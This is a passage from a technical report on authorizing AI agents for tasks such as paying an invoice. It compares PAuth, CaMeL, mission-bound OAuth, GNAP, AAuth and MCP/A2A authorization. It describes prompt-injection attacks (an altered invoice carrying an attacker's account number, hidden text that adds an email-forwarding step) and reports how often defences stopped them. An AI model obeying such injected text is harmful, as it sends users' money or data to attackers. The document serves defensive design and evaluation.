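PAuth helps less when a value comes from a document. The bank can find €240 in the user's instruction, but a language model has to read the account number from the invoice. PAuth represents such a value with a placeholder that matches nothing, so the bank would ask the user about any account the agent supplied. The condition that the invoice match the quote has the same problem.

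The agent can avoid this question by reading the invoice first and proposing a more specific task, with the account number highlighted, for the user to confirm and sign. If the number is the attacker's, the signed task now contains it.

| How the task identifies the payee | The bank's response to an order for the attacker's account |
|---|---|
| The account on the invoice | Asks the user |
| A number that the agent copied from the invoice and the user confirmed | Pays without asking |
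| Alder's entry in the user's saved payees | Asks the user, because the account differs from its own record |

The last option is the safest if the user saved Alder's account number before the attack, because the bank can then put that number in a signed envelope and ignore the one on the invoice.

In one of Sharma and colleagues' test tasks, a user asks the agent to return a payment of 10.00 that a friend has just sent, and the bank takes the recipient from its list of transactions. But the published slice selects the first recent incoming payment of 10.00 without checking that a friend sent it. If a colleague had also sent 10.00, the refund could go to the wrong person.

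### How AuthBench tested it

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on their benchmark, AuthBench. It combines 95 tasks from AgentDojo, a set of simulated services for studying prompt injection, with five new shopping tasks that involve both a shop and a bank. Some AgentDojo tasks leave the agent to look up a value, so the researchers also wrote versions that state it. For example, they added the new amount, 1200.00, to a request to update a rent payment.

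The attacks were calls that deviated from a correct run of each task. They changed an amount or recipient, used a tool the task didn't need, or skipped a condition.

| Wording of the tasks | Legitimate tasks completed without a question | Adversarial calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71 of 100 | 634 of 634 |
| Fully specified | 100 of 100 | 634 of 634 |

Here "blocked" means that the server would ask the user, who could still approve the call.

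The perfect scores mainly show that a language model can translate clear English into a correct slice, because once the slice is correct, a changed amount is bound to fail the comparison. Two of the authors inspected GPT-4.1's slices and judged them correct for all 100 tasks. The fully specified tasks skip the difficult step of finding missing values, which the researchers had already looked up and written in. In real use, the agent might copy such a value from an altered invoice, and AuthBench doesn't test whether anyone would notice.

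### What PAuth assumes

PAuth requires an unambiguous task that the user has reviewed carefully. Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem, which an agent could reduce by restating the task for the user to confirm. Users may confirm without paying attention, as with any other approval, but they only have to confirm once per task. They might otherwise have to approve every call, and 44 of the 100 test tasks needed at least three calls.

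Each participating server also needs a capable language model and has to pay for translation, which cost between $0.002 and $0.038 per task in the tests. Sharma and colleagues argue that a translation error will nearly always cause an unnecessary question, because a faulty rule is unlikely to match an attacker's payment by chance. This argument doesn't cover a translation that omits a condition. If the bank's model left out "if it matches the quote", the bank could pay Alder €240 without asking, even if the invoice was for different work.

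PAuth trusts each server only about data for which that server is the authority. Citi is the authority on a Citi balance, but a mail provider is the authority only on which messages it holds. The mail provider could truthfully sign an envelope confirming that an email contains the attacker's account number, but that signature wouldn't prove that the account belongs to Alder.

Every participating server also receives the whole task. If the user adds "and tell my sister I can't afford the holiday now", the bank receives that as well. In the credit card example, Chase learns the Citi balance from the envelope. Sharma and colleagues reply that a server can't check an agent against a task it hasn't seen, and that a user who links two accounts in a task accepts the disclosure. A user could send the bank a separate, shorter task, but the bank then couldn't check any conditions that depend on the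 omitted parts.

PAuth also leaves it to the bank to refuse a repeated payment.

### Limiting what untrusted text can influence

PAuth makes the bank check the agent, whereas CaMeL, a design from 2025, restricts what the agent can do with text it reads. One language model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes the whole plan as a program. A second model reads untrusted documents but can't use tools. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the software running the plan labels each value with its sources and permitted readers, then checks those labels against a policy before every tool call.

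For the Alder task, the plan would compare the two amounts and pay if they match. Hidden text in the invoice can't add a step that forwards password-reset emails, because the planning model never reads the invoice. The text can still affect what the second model reports, including the account number. A policy could require the account number to come from the user's saved payees, so the software would refuse one from an email attachment.

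*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested CaMeL on teams of agents, using five language models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent used it separately. In every attack that still succeeded, one agent had included untrusted text in its instructions to another, whose planning model treated it as trusted. The researchers' extended version of CaMeL sends such text through a separate channel, and none of the attacks succeeded against it.

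The 12.9% average combines very different results across models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and never against GPT-5.5, although Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks might work. CaMeL also makes agents less useful. On a benchmark of industrial tasks, it cut the agents' success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures happened because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. For example, an agent that found two invoices from Alder couldn't add a step to ask which one to pay.

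These tests used no policies on values, so they measured whether an attack could add actions to the plan. An attacker can also influence which of the planned steps the agent takes. For example, an invoice for €240 leads the agent to the payment step even if an attacker wrote it. In Choi and colleagues' tests with false data, only CaMeL's strictest setting, which combines policies with the closest tracking of values, stopped every attack. The other defences let through between 22.2% and 50.0% of attacks. Choi and colleagues warn that such policies are hard to write and that close tracking often makes agents less useful.

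CaMeL runs in the agent's own software, so the bank can't tell whether CaMeL checked a payment order. A bank that doesn't trust the agent's provider still needs its own check.

### Keeping a record of the task

An agent that spends two days watching for Alder's invoice may use dozens of mail tokens and one payment token, but ordinary OAuth doesn't link them to the same task. *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes that the authorization server keep a record of the task, called a mission, and that every token refer to that record.

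*Mission-Bound OAuth Profile*, McGuinness's earlier account of the idea, argues that RAR isn't enough for this because it describes permissions but not the task they serve. A RAR object has no identifier, so two tokens issued ten minutes apart for the same task have nothing in common that a server could look up. It also has no state that a server could change when the task ends. Because the client requests permissions directly, there is no separate statement of the task to compare them with.

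For the bank's part of the Alder task, the client could submit this description:

```json
{
  "goal": "Pay the invoice from Alder Plumbing if it matches the €240 quote",
  "resources": ["https://api.bank.example/payments"],
  "constraints": ["Pay no more than €240"],
  "expires_at": "2026-12-09T09:00:00Z"
}
```

The authorization server derives the necessary permissions from the goal and expresses them in the RAR format. The user must see these permissions as well as the goal, because the server may have derived them incorrectly. After the user approves, the server creates a mission with an identifier, an expiry time and a state (active, revoked or expired). Every access token includes the mission's identifier, and the server issues or renews tokens only while the mission is active.

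The user can therefore cancel the whole task at once, and an auditor can find everything the agent did for it. As with any revocation, the bank has to check for the cancellation, or it will keep accepting access tokens issued earlier.

The permissions can still be looser than the goal. In McGuinness's example, the goal allows accounting adjustments "under $500", but the derived permission sets a maximum of $500, which also allows exactly $500. The standard limit on amounts applies to each payment separately, so the agent could pay €240 twice. None of the draft's standard limits specifies a payee's account, so the bank would have to define its own. The draft includes no test of whether an action serves the mission's purpose, and it leaves checks on individual actions to a separate layer. A mission to pay Alder therefore wouldn't by itself stop €240 from going to the attacker.

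The main argument against missions is that they make the authorization server responsible for too much. If the server fails, agents can't renew their tokens and their tasks stall. An intruder who gained control of it could reactivate cancelled tasks as well as issue tokens. The staff who run a company's login system rarely know when a repair or an audit has finished, so they can't end its mission at the right time. If agents keep needing permissions outside their missions, developers may request very broad missions at the start, as they already do with scopes.

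*Why a Mission Authority Server* describes moving the record to a separate server that issues no tokens. The authorization server can then deal mainly with credentials, but the second server must also stay available. A more cautious designer could avoid long-lived permissions and seek approval for each important step.

McGuinness acknowledges that missions add overhead without benefit for single requests. If the invoice has already arrived, a per-action token is simpler. A mission is more useful for the two-day task, but the mail provider and the bank have separate authorization servers, so one would have to accept a mission created by the other. A companion draft covers this. The main draft is an individual proposal that expires on 7 January 2027.

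### Evidence of what the user approved

A mission also preserves evidence for later disputes. The authorization server hashes the task description and the approved permissions separately, and includes the permissions hash in each token. If someone later changes €240 to €2,400 in the stored permissions, the hash no longer matches. An optional companion adds a hash of the information on the consent screen. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also includes evidence of the user's consent in its plan for combining OAuth extensions.

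*Mission-Bound OAuth Profile* acknowledges that the hashes don't prove that the server displayed the permissions accurately or that the user understood them. A faulty server could show €240, record €2,400, and calculate a valid hash of the wrong record. The phone signature used for dynamic linking is stronger evidence, because the server can't create it alone.

In the altered invoice case, either kind of evidence would show that the user approved the attacker's account, which would help the bank more than the user. A fairer record would also include where the account number came from and the result of the name check. An adjudicator could then see that the number came from an email attachment and whether the bank had warned the user.

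### Resources that an agent acquires during a task

An agent can also gain new powers during a task. Suppose Alder keeps its invoices on a customer website, and the agent has to register there to download one. The user has allowed the registration, but the new login might also let the agent order repairs on credit.

*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that may spend $20 on one isolated cloud computer with read-only access. The price, order and delivery are correct, but the computer comes with an administrator's credentials. A spending limit also can't stop an agent from acquiring too many free resources, and a refund returns the money without necessarily cancelling the credentials.

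The proposed solution is a broker, a program that receives each new resource before the agent can use it. The provider gives the broker evidence of what the resource can do, and the broker checks whether the resource, combined with everything the agent already has, stays within the task's limits. If so, the agent can use the resource through the broker but never receives the credentials. If the evidence is missing or unclear, the resource stays locked.

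Zhu and Wang tested 18 cases in which an agent's tool calls could start software in Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers. Both legitimate cases succeeded, and none of the 16 unsafe ones led to an unauthorized start. They designed these cases themselves, and the protection depends on every new resource passing through the broker and on the provider describing it accurately. A plumber's website probably has no way to send a broker a description of what its logins can do, so the broker would keep the new login locked and the user would have to download the invoice themselves.

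## Replacing OAuth instead of extending it

A bank could handle the Alder payment with OAuth by describing it with Rich Authorization Requests (RAR), reaching the user through CIBA and tying the token to a key with DPoP. Each extension has its own specification, and an agent can't assume an unfamiliar bank supports all three. Some engineers have therefore designed new protocols that include such features from the start.

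The IETF published one alternative to OAuth, the *Grant Negotiation and Authorization Protocol* (GNAP), as RFC 9635 in October 2024. Richer and Imbault (2024) explain that GNAP serves many of the same uses as OAuth but isn't an extension of it or directly compatible with it. They expect many organisations to run both.

### The Alder payment in GNAP

An ordinary OAuth flow begins with a link in the user's browser. In GNAP, the client begins by sending a JSON request straight to the authorization server:

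```json
{
  "access_token": {
    "access": [
      {
        "type": "payment_initiation",
        "locations": ["https://api.bank.example/payments"],
        "actions": ["initiate"],
        "instructedAmount": {"currency": "EUR", "amount": "240.00"},
        "creditorName": "Alder Plumbing",
        "creditorAccount": {"iban": "DE02120300000000202051"}
      }
    ]
  },
  "client": {
    "display": {"name": "Invoice agent"},
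    "key": {
      "proof": "httpsig",
      "jwk": {"kty": "EC", "crv": "P-256", "x": "QpSy...", "y": "37HL..."}
    }
  },
  "interact": {"start": ["redirect"]}
}
```

The `access` list describes the payment and uses the same common fields as RAR. Richer, who edited GNAP, also worked on RAR with Lodderstedt and colleagues, which probably explains the resemblance. The `key` field holds the client's public key, and the client signs the request with the matching private key. This key identifies one particular copy of the client, so the client doesn't have to register with the bank first, though the bank can still refuse a client it doesn't know. The rest of the exchange runs as follows:

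1. The authorization server checks the signature and the payment description. It returns the address of an approval page, a second address for continuing the request, and a token for using that second address.
2. The client opens the approval page, where the user logs in and approves the payment.
3. The client calls the continuation address and signs with the same key. Until the user decides, the server tells it to wait and call again.
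4. After approval, the server returns an access token and the approved details. The token works only with the client's key, unless the server marks it as a bearer token.
5. The client sends the payment order with the token and a new signature. With GNAP's HTTP signature method, the signature must cover the order's contents. If the payment service verifies it, a compromised gateway can't change €240 to €2,400, as it could with DPoP.

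If the user is away from the client, for example on a train, the client can omit `interact` from its request and identify the user instead. The server can then contact the user through their phone while the client polls, much as in CIBA.

The continuation address may still work after approval. If Alder's final bill comes to €244, the client can send a new description there instead of starting again. The bank decides whether the change needs another approval. A higher amount should need one, but a lower amount may not. The client can also cancel the request there, which CIBA doesn't allow.

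| Task | With OAuth | With GNAP |
|---|---|---|
| Describe one payment | RAR | The `access` list |
| Change the permission later | A step-up and a new authorization request | A change to the same grant |
| Get approval on another device | CIBA or the device flow | A choice of interaction methods, or contact by the server |
| Tie the token to a key | DPoP or mutual TLS | The default |

GNAP shares RAR's weaknesses. Each bank still has to define its own payment type, prevent a second payment and check the payee's account.

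### Why GNAP hasn't displaced OAuth

The Interledger Foundation's Open Payments, an interface for payments between accounts at different providers, uses GNAP. But MCP, which could have been GNAP's best opportunity for adoption among agents, uses OAuth instead. Public figures on GNAP's use are scarce, so it is hard to say which of several likely reasons for its limited adoption matters most.

Timing is one reason few have adopted GNAP. CIBA appeared in 2021, and RAR and DPoP in 2023, so OAuth already had most of these features when GNAP became a standard. A bank could add them one at a time and keep its existing clients working. With GNAP, it would have to run a second system that few clients could use, and a client's developer would have little reason to support GNAP until more banks did.

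OAuth's extensions have continued to overlap with GNAP. The IETF lists slides on HTTP message signatures and deferred token responses for the OAuth working group's July 2026 sessions, and GNAP already includes both ideas. Richer himself co-authored the OAuth proposal on message signatures.

Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, argues in *AAuth Protocol* (2026) that GNAP leaves so many options open that developers must make dozens of choices before two systems can work together. GNAP's two interoperability profiles, one for browser redirects and one for approval on a second device, settle some of those choices. Richer (2020), in *Grant Negotiation and Authorization Protocol*, names Hardt as a member of the team that drafted the GNAP working group's starting document.

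### AAuth

Hardt's own replacement, AAuth, divides the authorization server's work between two servers. A person server, which the user chooses, represents the user to every service. An access server represents one service and applies its policy. Hardt argues that OAuth gives both jobs to a server on the service's side and so confuses the user's interests with the service's.

If the bank has an access server, the Alder payment goes like this:

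1. The agent creates a key pair and gets an agent token from its provider. The token ties the agent's identifier to its key and should last no more than 24 hours.
2. The agent asks the person server for a person token addressed to the bank. The person server can ask the user whether this agent may act for them there. The token lasts at most an hour and grants no permissions itself.
3. The agent signs the payment order and sends it with the person token. The bank refuses and returns a resource token, its own signed statement of the access the agent needs.
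4. The agent takes the resource token to the person server, with a reason for the request if it wishes. The user can question the agent before deciding.
5. The person server forwards the request to the bank's access server, which applies the bank's policy and issues an auth token.
6. The agent repeats the order with the auth token and a new signature.

Simpler requests need fewer steps. The bank could show exchange rates to any agent with an agent token, and a balance to an agent with a person token. A plumber's website that has no access server could accept an auth token from the person server. A service can also keep its existing OAuth login and wrap the OAuth token in one that works only with the agent's signature.

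In step 3, the bank can instead hold the order until the agent returns with an auth token. The bank then carries out the order once, saves the result, and returns it if the agent presents the same token again. This helps an agent that has lost its connection and doesn't know whether Alder has been paid.

AAuth's main shortcoming for this payment is that the base draft describes access with scopes, so a resource token for `payments.write` would again cover any payee and amount. An extension called R3 replaces the scope with a more exact description. In AAuth Explorer's *Vocabulary-Based Access*, an agent lists the tools it needs, the service puts the permitted operations in a signed document, and the token lists what the access server granted. That example distinguishes one tool from another but doesn't show a €240 limit.

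The user could also approve a mission, which is a plain-language description of the task. The person server would then judge each later request against it. Hardt avoids a machine-readable policy. He argues that RAR's types become unmanageable across many unrelated services, and that no policy language can determine whether a $10,000 flight is reasonable for a weekend trip. A person, or an AI system that the person server trusts, has to decide. But the bank never sees the mission, so it can't check the payment against it.

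A bank also couldn't rely entirely on a server the user has chosen. A person token shows that the bank is dealing with the same person as before but doesn't identify that person, so the bank has to link the token to a customer. European law also requires the bank to obtain strong authentication for many payments. AAuth allows for this by letting the bank require the user to visit the bank's own approval page first.

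In June 2026, Hardt reported three deployments of AAuth and four on the way, but wasn't sure it had gained traction, according to the IETF's meeting minutes. The September draft lists four implementations, all described as exploratory. One comes from Hardt's company and two from a single outside developer. The draft also introduced the person token and renamed the endpoint that issues auth tokens, so early adopters had to change their software. The draft is an individual proposal and expires on 29 March 2027.

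Rosenberg and White's 2025 draft is also called AAuth but is unrelated to Hardt's. They proposed identifying callers by personal details. They acknowledged that a language model could supply a famous person's date of birth from its training data, and proposed asking for more details. Lombardo compared the method to an obsolete OAuth flow in which the client handles the user's password. In January 2026, Hardt titled an early version of his AAuth *Agent Auth Protocol*, a name another project now uses.

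### The Agent Auth Protocol

That project comes from the team behind Better Auth, a software kit developers use to add logins to their services. In *Agent Auth Protocol*, de Campos and Engida aim for a protocol that products can adopt now, on top of their existing web interfaces and MCP tools.

Better Auth's *Agent Auth* describes a protocol in which an agent discovers a service, registers, requests approval, and then uses its granted capabilities with short-lived signed JWTs. Each capability is an operation that the service offers. For the Alder task, the bank could grant a payment capability limited to a maximum of €240 and to Alder's account number. The bank's server would verify the agent on each call and check the amount and account against those limits.

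This checks the operands as well as the operator, in Sharma and colleagues' terms, and doesn't need a separate person server. But the bank would still have to prevent a second payment. Each service also defines its own capabilities. A directory helps an agent find the ones that suit its task, such as the bank's payment operation, but doesn't make two banks' operations alike.

Better Auth warns that its implementation is not yet stable. At a 2026 workshop (AI Engineer, 2026), de Campos said that a second version would address long-lived agents, groups of agents and company policies. A company that builds on the first version will probably have to revise its work.

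### Whether to extend or replace

At the OAuth working group's meeting on 1 June 2026, Hardt said that OAuth lacks the right foundation for what agents need. His draft gives the reasons. An OAuth client has a separate identifier at each authorization server instead of an identity of its own. It normally has to register before use, its tokens are usually bearer tokens, and services don't sign their demands for permission. OAuth also has no built-in record of a task and no server that represents the user across services.

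Much of this criticism applies to OAuth without its extensions. DPoP ties tokens to keys, the transaction challenge lets a bank sign its demand, and McGuinness's proposal adds a record of the task. Hardt replies that a collection of extensions lacks the coherence of a protocol designed as a whole. His case is strongest for the person server, because OAuth's extensions don't give the user one place to supervise an agent's dealings with many unrelated services.

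At the same meeting, Pieter Kasselman, who co-wrote the transaction challenge with Rosomakho and colleagues, said that small additions to existing OAuth systems can help people now, while replacing the infrastructure could take nearly a decade. GNAP's history supports him. The standard was finished four years after the design team's 2020 draft, and it hasn't been widely adopted.

Hardt and Kasselman partly agree. Hardt said that people should keep using OAuth if it meets their needs, and that small additions to it are useful work. Kasselman acknowledged that the existing infrastructure may need a bigger overhaul in the long term. The group's chair suggested discussing AAuth within the OAuth group before deciding whether it needs its own group.

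Hardt proposed that anyone bringing a new draft should define the problem and explain why nothing else can solve it. A designer can apply the same test:

| Approach | When to consider it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth with extensions | The services already use OAuth, and the agent deals with a few known ones | The designer has to choose the extensions and test them together |
| GNAP | One organisation or industry group controls both the clients and the servers, and permissions change during a task | Few outside clients and services support it |
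| AAuth | Agents meet many unfamiliar services, and users need one place to supervise them | The draft is still changing, and users need a person server they can trust |
| Agent Auth Protocol | A service wants to offer agents specific operations with limits and can tolerate changes | The implementation is unstable, and clients need to support the protocol |

The Alder payment does not meet Hardt's test for replacing OAuth, because the user's bank is known in advance and OAuth's extensions provide ways to describe, approve and protect a single payment. The case for replacement is stronger for Alice's picnic assistant, which may have to book with a park service it has never dealt with, but its developer would still need OAuth for services that support nothing else.

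## What agent protocols and products support

By December 2026, every mechanism described so far had a specification or draft, but there was much less working software. MCP, which connects agents to tools, standardises scope step-up but none of the other mechanisms in the table below. A2A, which connects agents to one another, lets a task wait for permission but doesn't define what the permission request should contain.

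Some products support features that the protocols omit. MuleSoft sells a gateway that controls traffic between agents and company services, and has added CIBA so that a person can approve high-risk operations. Apereo's *OpenID Connect* documents CIBA for the login server CAS. ConnectID builds its February 2026 profile on both CIBA and RAR. The login server Keycloak supports DPoP, and Okta's Identity Threat Protection can receive CAEP events.

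| Mechanism | Status as a standard | MCP, July 2026 | A2A | Example of support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope step-up | Standard error code since 2012 | Recommended | Tasks can pause, but no format for scopes | WunderGraph's MCP server |
| Fresh or stronger login (RFC 9470) | Standard since 2023 | Absent | No format | WorkOS's workaround for MCP servers |
| RAR | Standard since 2023 | Absent, under discussion | No format | Raiffeisen's banking services |
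| Transaction challenge | Individual draft | Absent | No format | Draft only |
| CIBA | OpenID standard since 2021 | Absent | No format | MuleSoft, Apereo |
| Transaction tokens | Adopted IETF draft | Absent | No format | Keycloak, Tokenetes |
| Attenuable tokens | Individual IETF drafts | Absent | No format | Fly.io's macaroons |
| Key-binding | Mutual TLS since 2020, DPoP since 2023 | Absent | An agent can require mutual TLS for connections | Keycloak |
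| CAEP | OpenID standard since 2025 | Absent | No format | Okta |

A gap in the MCP column is less serious if the MCP server can fill it without any change to the agent's software. For example, an accounting company's MCP server that sits between the agent and the bank can send the bank a RAR object or a CIBA request, and the bank can use transaction tokens internally. DPoP between the agent and the MCP server does need support in the agent's software, because a client that can't sign proofs can't use a key-bound token. The disadvantage of relying on the MCP server is that the bank has to trust the accounting company's software to identify which agent placed the order.

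### What MCP requires and leaves out

Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Under its July specification, a server reached over the web should follow the OAuth rules, while a server that runs as a local program and communicates through standard input and output should take its credentials from its environment. A payment tool on the user's laptop might therefore use a fixed key from a settings file, with no consent screen or step-up.

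If a web deployment uses authorization, the client must name the MCP server it wants a token for, and the server must reject tokens issued for any other service. The server also can't forward the agent's token to another service, such as a bank, so it needs its own permission there. The specification recommends scope step-up but doesn't require it. The ten standards it lists as its basis don't include RFC 9470, RAR, CIBA or DPoP.

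Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six refinements in the July version of MCP and finds no fundamentally new authorization concepts. For example, a client must now check the sender's identifier when an authorization response includes one. It also must not reuse credentials from one authorization server at another. These rules help an agent that connects to many servers avoid sending a bank's authorization code to an impostor, but they don't give it a way to describe a specific transaction, such as a €240 payment.

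The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has two official extensions that add authorization features. One lets software log in as itself, without a user, and the other lets a company manage its employees' access. Each works only if the client supports it.

RAR could become another extension. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) authorization group's charter, published on 2 June 2026, listed an active subgroup working on RAR. A later charter closed the subgroups' separate channels but kept RAR open for discussion. The group can only give feedback on proposals, which MCP's maintainers then accept or reject. The June charter also marked a subgroup whose work included DPoP as "completed", although DPoP is not one of the two official extensions.

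CIBA is at an earlier stage. In June 2026, a speaker at MCP Dev Summit Bengaluru proposed it for agents that run in the background.

### Sending the user to a web page

MCP servers can ask the user for something during a tool call, which the specification calls elicitation. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) defines two modes. In form mode, the client collects the answer and can read it. In URL mode, the user answers on a web page that the client can't see, so servers must use this mode for passwords and payment credentials. With the accounting company's server, the Alder payment could work like this:

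1. The agent calls the server's payment tool.
2. The server has no permission from the bank for this payment, so it returns a web address and a message explaining why the user should open it.
3. The client shows the user the address's domain and asks whether to open the page.
4. The user opens it. The server checks who they are and sends them on to the bank, where they approve the payment.
5. The bank issues a token to the MCP server, which stores it under the user's identity. The agent never receives this token.
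6. The client repeats the tool call. If the approval is complete, the server pays Alder.

If the bank supports RAR, the server can send the bank the Alder object in step 4, and the user approves a payment of exactly €240 to a particular account. If the server asks for `payments:write` instead and keeps the token, the agent could order more payments later without the user seeing another page.

In step 3, the client reports "accept" when the user agrees to open the page. A server that treated this as approval of the payment would pay Alder before the user had seen the amount. Model Context Protocol (2026) also removed an earlier version's completion notice, so the client has to repeat the call to check whether the user has finished.

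In step 4, the server checks that the person logged in to the browser is the user who made the tool call. This prevents an account takeover that WorkOS describes, in which Alice starts a request and tricks Bob into opening the link. Bob logs in and approves access to his own account, but the server stores the resulting token under Alice's name.

A server also can't use URL mode to authorize the client's access to the server itself, and the client's own token stays the same. WorkOS distinguishes this from asking an already authorized user to confirm an action, but warns that the specification doesn't make the boundary clear. Servers may prompt the user only while they are processing a client's request, so they can't use elicitation to contact the user hours later. Descope, which sells login software, says this rule closes a route for phishing.

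An MCP server can use CIBA to reach a user who is away from the client, without MCP itself supporting it. In a tutorial, Descope connects CIBA to Claude Code through a custom MCP server, so the agent can pause while the user approves on another device. A developer who follows this approach still has to make the approval prompt show the amount and the payee.

### Managing access for a whole company

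The enterprise extension became stable by July 2026, according to InfoQ's *Model Context Protocol Adds Centralised Auth for Enterprise* (2026). It replaces the consent screen for each MCP server with a single company login. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes the flow:

1. An employee logs in to the MCP client through the company's identity provider, the system that manages staff accounts.
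2. The client asks the identity provider for permission to use a particular MCP server.
3. The identity provider applies the company's policy, such as a rule that only bookkeepers may use the payment server. If the policy allows access, it issues a signed grant.
4. The client exchanges the grant for an access token at the MCP server's authorization server.

A company can use this extension to give a new bookkeeper access to dozens of servers and to withdraw it in one place when they leave. It can also restrict the scopes. But the identity provider decides on access before the agent has found an invoice, so its decision doesn't cover the amount or the payee. The extension also removes consent screens, where an employee might notice that an agent has too much access. A company that wants someone to approve each payment has to add that step elsewhere.

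The documentation says revocation takes effect immediately across all clients. The identity provider can refuse new grants at once, but it isn't involved in individual tool calls. An access token the client already holds could therefore keep working until it expires, unless the MCP server receives notice of the revocation, for example through a CAEP event.

### How an A2A task waits for permission

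An agent that takes tasks through A2A publishes a card listing the login methods it accepts, such as OAuth with certain scopes, an API key or mutual TLS. These methods control who may contact the agent. If the agent discovers during a task that it needs more permissions, A2A pauses the task.

Suppose the main agent delegates the Alder payment to a bookkeeping agent, and the bank refuses the order. The bookkeeping agent changes the task's state to `auth-required` and attaches a message explaining what it needs. The main agent can ask the user or pass the request to whichever agent gave it the task. The bookkeeping agent normally receives the new credential outside A2A, for example from the bank's authorization server, and then resumes the task.

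A2A leaves the contents of that message to the developers. One agent could write "I need permission to pay", and another could attach a complete RAR object. Developers also have to decide who may approve the payment, how the credential reaches the bookkeeping agent, and how long the task can wait. Two agents that support the pause may therefore be unable to complete a payment together.

The transaction challenge shows why a shared format would help. The draft by Rosomakho and colleagues allows the bank's signed challenge to pass unchanged through several agents. But it lets each deployment decide how to pass the challenge along, and suggests only that the message keep it separate from ordinary text. An agent is not allowed to tell the bank that it supports challenges unless it can get them to a suitable client. If the bookkeeping agent has no such arrangement with the main agent, it can't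 announce support, and a careful bank will refuse the payment.

### Specifications without matching software

Scope step-up is the one mechanism from the table that MCP describes in detail, but even it has been missing from popular software. In February 2026, *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (gurudatta-stripe, 2026) reported that version 2.4.21 of the code editor Cursor gave the user no way to grant a missing scope. An MCP server had correctly refused a tool call and named the scope it needed, `product_write`. Cursor showed the error, but the user had to log out completely and start again.

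The reply on Cursor's forum may explain why nobody had fixed this earlier. The person who answered offered to pass the report to the team but had trouble finding an MCP server that used scopes this way. All the servers they used gave the client the same permissions as the user's account. If that is common, client developers have little reason to build step-up authorization, and server developers who add narrow scopes risk breaking the clients their customers use.

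Brennenstuhl's *Agent authorization, on the record* checks 39 public MCP servers against 23 requirements of the July specification. By 3 November, the project had observations for 611 of the 897 combinations of server and requirement. Much of the work relies on a scanner that reads the servers' public metadata. The metadata can show whether a server lists its scopes, but not whether it enforces them or whether a client responds correctly to a refusal.

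Login software also has gaps in its support. RAR has been a standard since May 2023, but in August 2026 DeCock wrote that Duende, whose login server he works on, was still "actively considering" it. He also advised developers to start describing their permissions in RAR, because the transaction challenge depends on it. Duende's customers could design their permissions this way, but they would have to write the RAR support themselves. *Monthly SIG Meeting (29th)* (2025) lists transaction tokens and Shared Signals on the Keycloak developers' agenda for November 2025.

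A designer should therefore test the exact versions of the client, the MCP server and the login server together. For the Alder task, the designer could start with read-only access, order the payment, and check whether the user gets a request they can approve.

### The queue for new standards

Proposals are arriving faster than people can review them. George Fletcher's count of 32 drafts on agents and delegation in six months came from a search he asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to run. According to the IETF's minutes of the 1 June meeting, seven of the drafts covered the mechanics of delegation, and several authors used the name "AIP" for different proposals. Fletcher said there was too much for one person to read, and asked how many of the drafts anyone had deployed and how many were AI-generated.

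Meeting time is scarce as well. Pieter Kasselman recalled that even when the group held three sessions at an IETF meeting, nobody got more than 20 minutes. At 20 minutes each, the 32 drafts would take almost 11 hours. Fletcher worried that a broader charter wouldn't help if the same three people did all the work. Bjorn Hjelm said people were proposing solutions before agreeing on what problem to solve.

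The group's chair, Rifaat Shekh-Yusef, wants evidence that people intend to deploy a new draft. This filters out proposals that nobody will use, but it also makes it harder to advance ideas that need a standard before anyone can deploy them. For example, a bank has little reason to issue transaction challenges until clients can handle them.

Zehavi's draft on RAR metadata had an advantage over most proposals because his employer, Raiffeisen, already used part of it. The group has since adopted the draft.

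The group has tried to make more room for proposals. Its July agenda included a talk on grouping related work, according to the IETF, and Flanagan reports that it scheduled more online meetings for October after those in September. Some proposals are also small enough to review quickly. Smith's draft *OAuth Authorization Server Metadata Parameter for Requiring DPoP*, which Shekh-Yusef put forward in December, defines a single field. The metadata that MCP requires resource servers to publish already has a field of the same name.

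An IETF standard wouldn't automatically become part of MCP, which has its own process for accepting proposals. Paul Carleton of Anthropic, who helps run MCP's authorization group, said at the June meeting that MCP publishes a list of priorities and that proposals outside it get no attention. Each proposal also needs a maintainer to sponsor it. Both the IETF and MCP would have to accept the transaction challenge, and client developers would then have to implement it.
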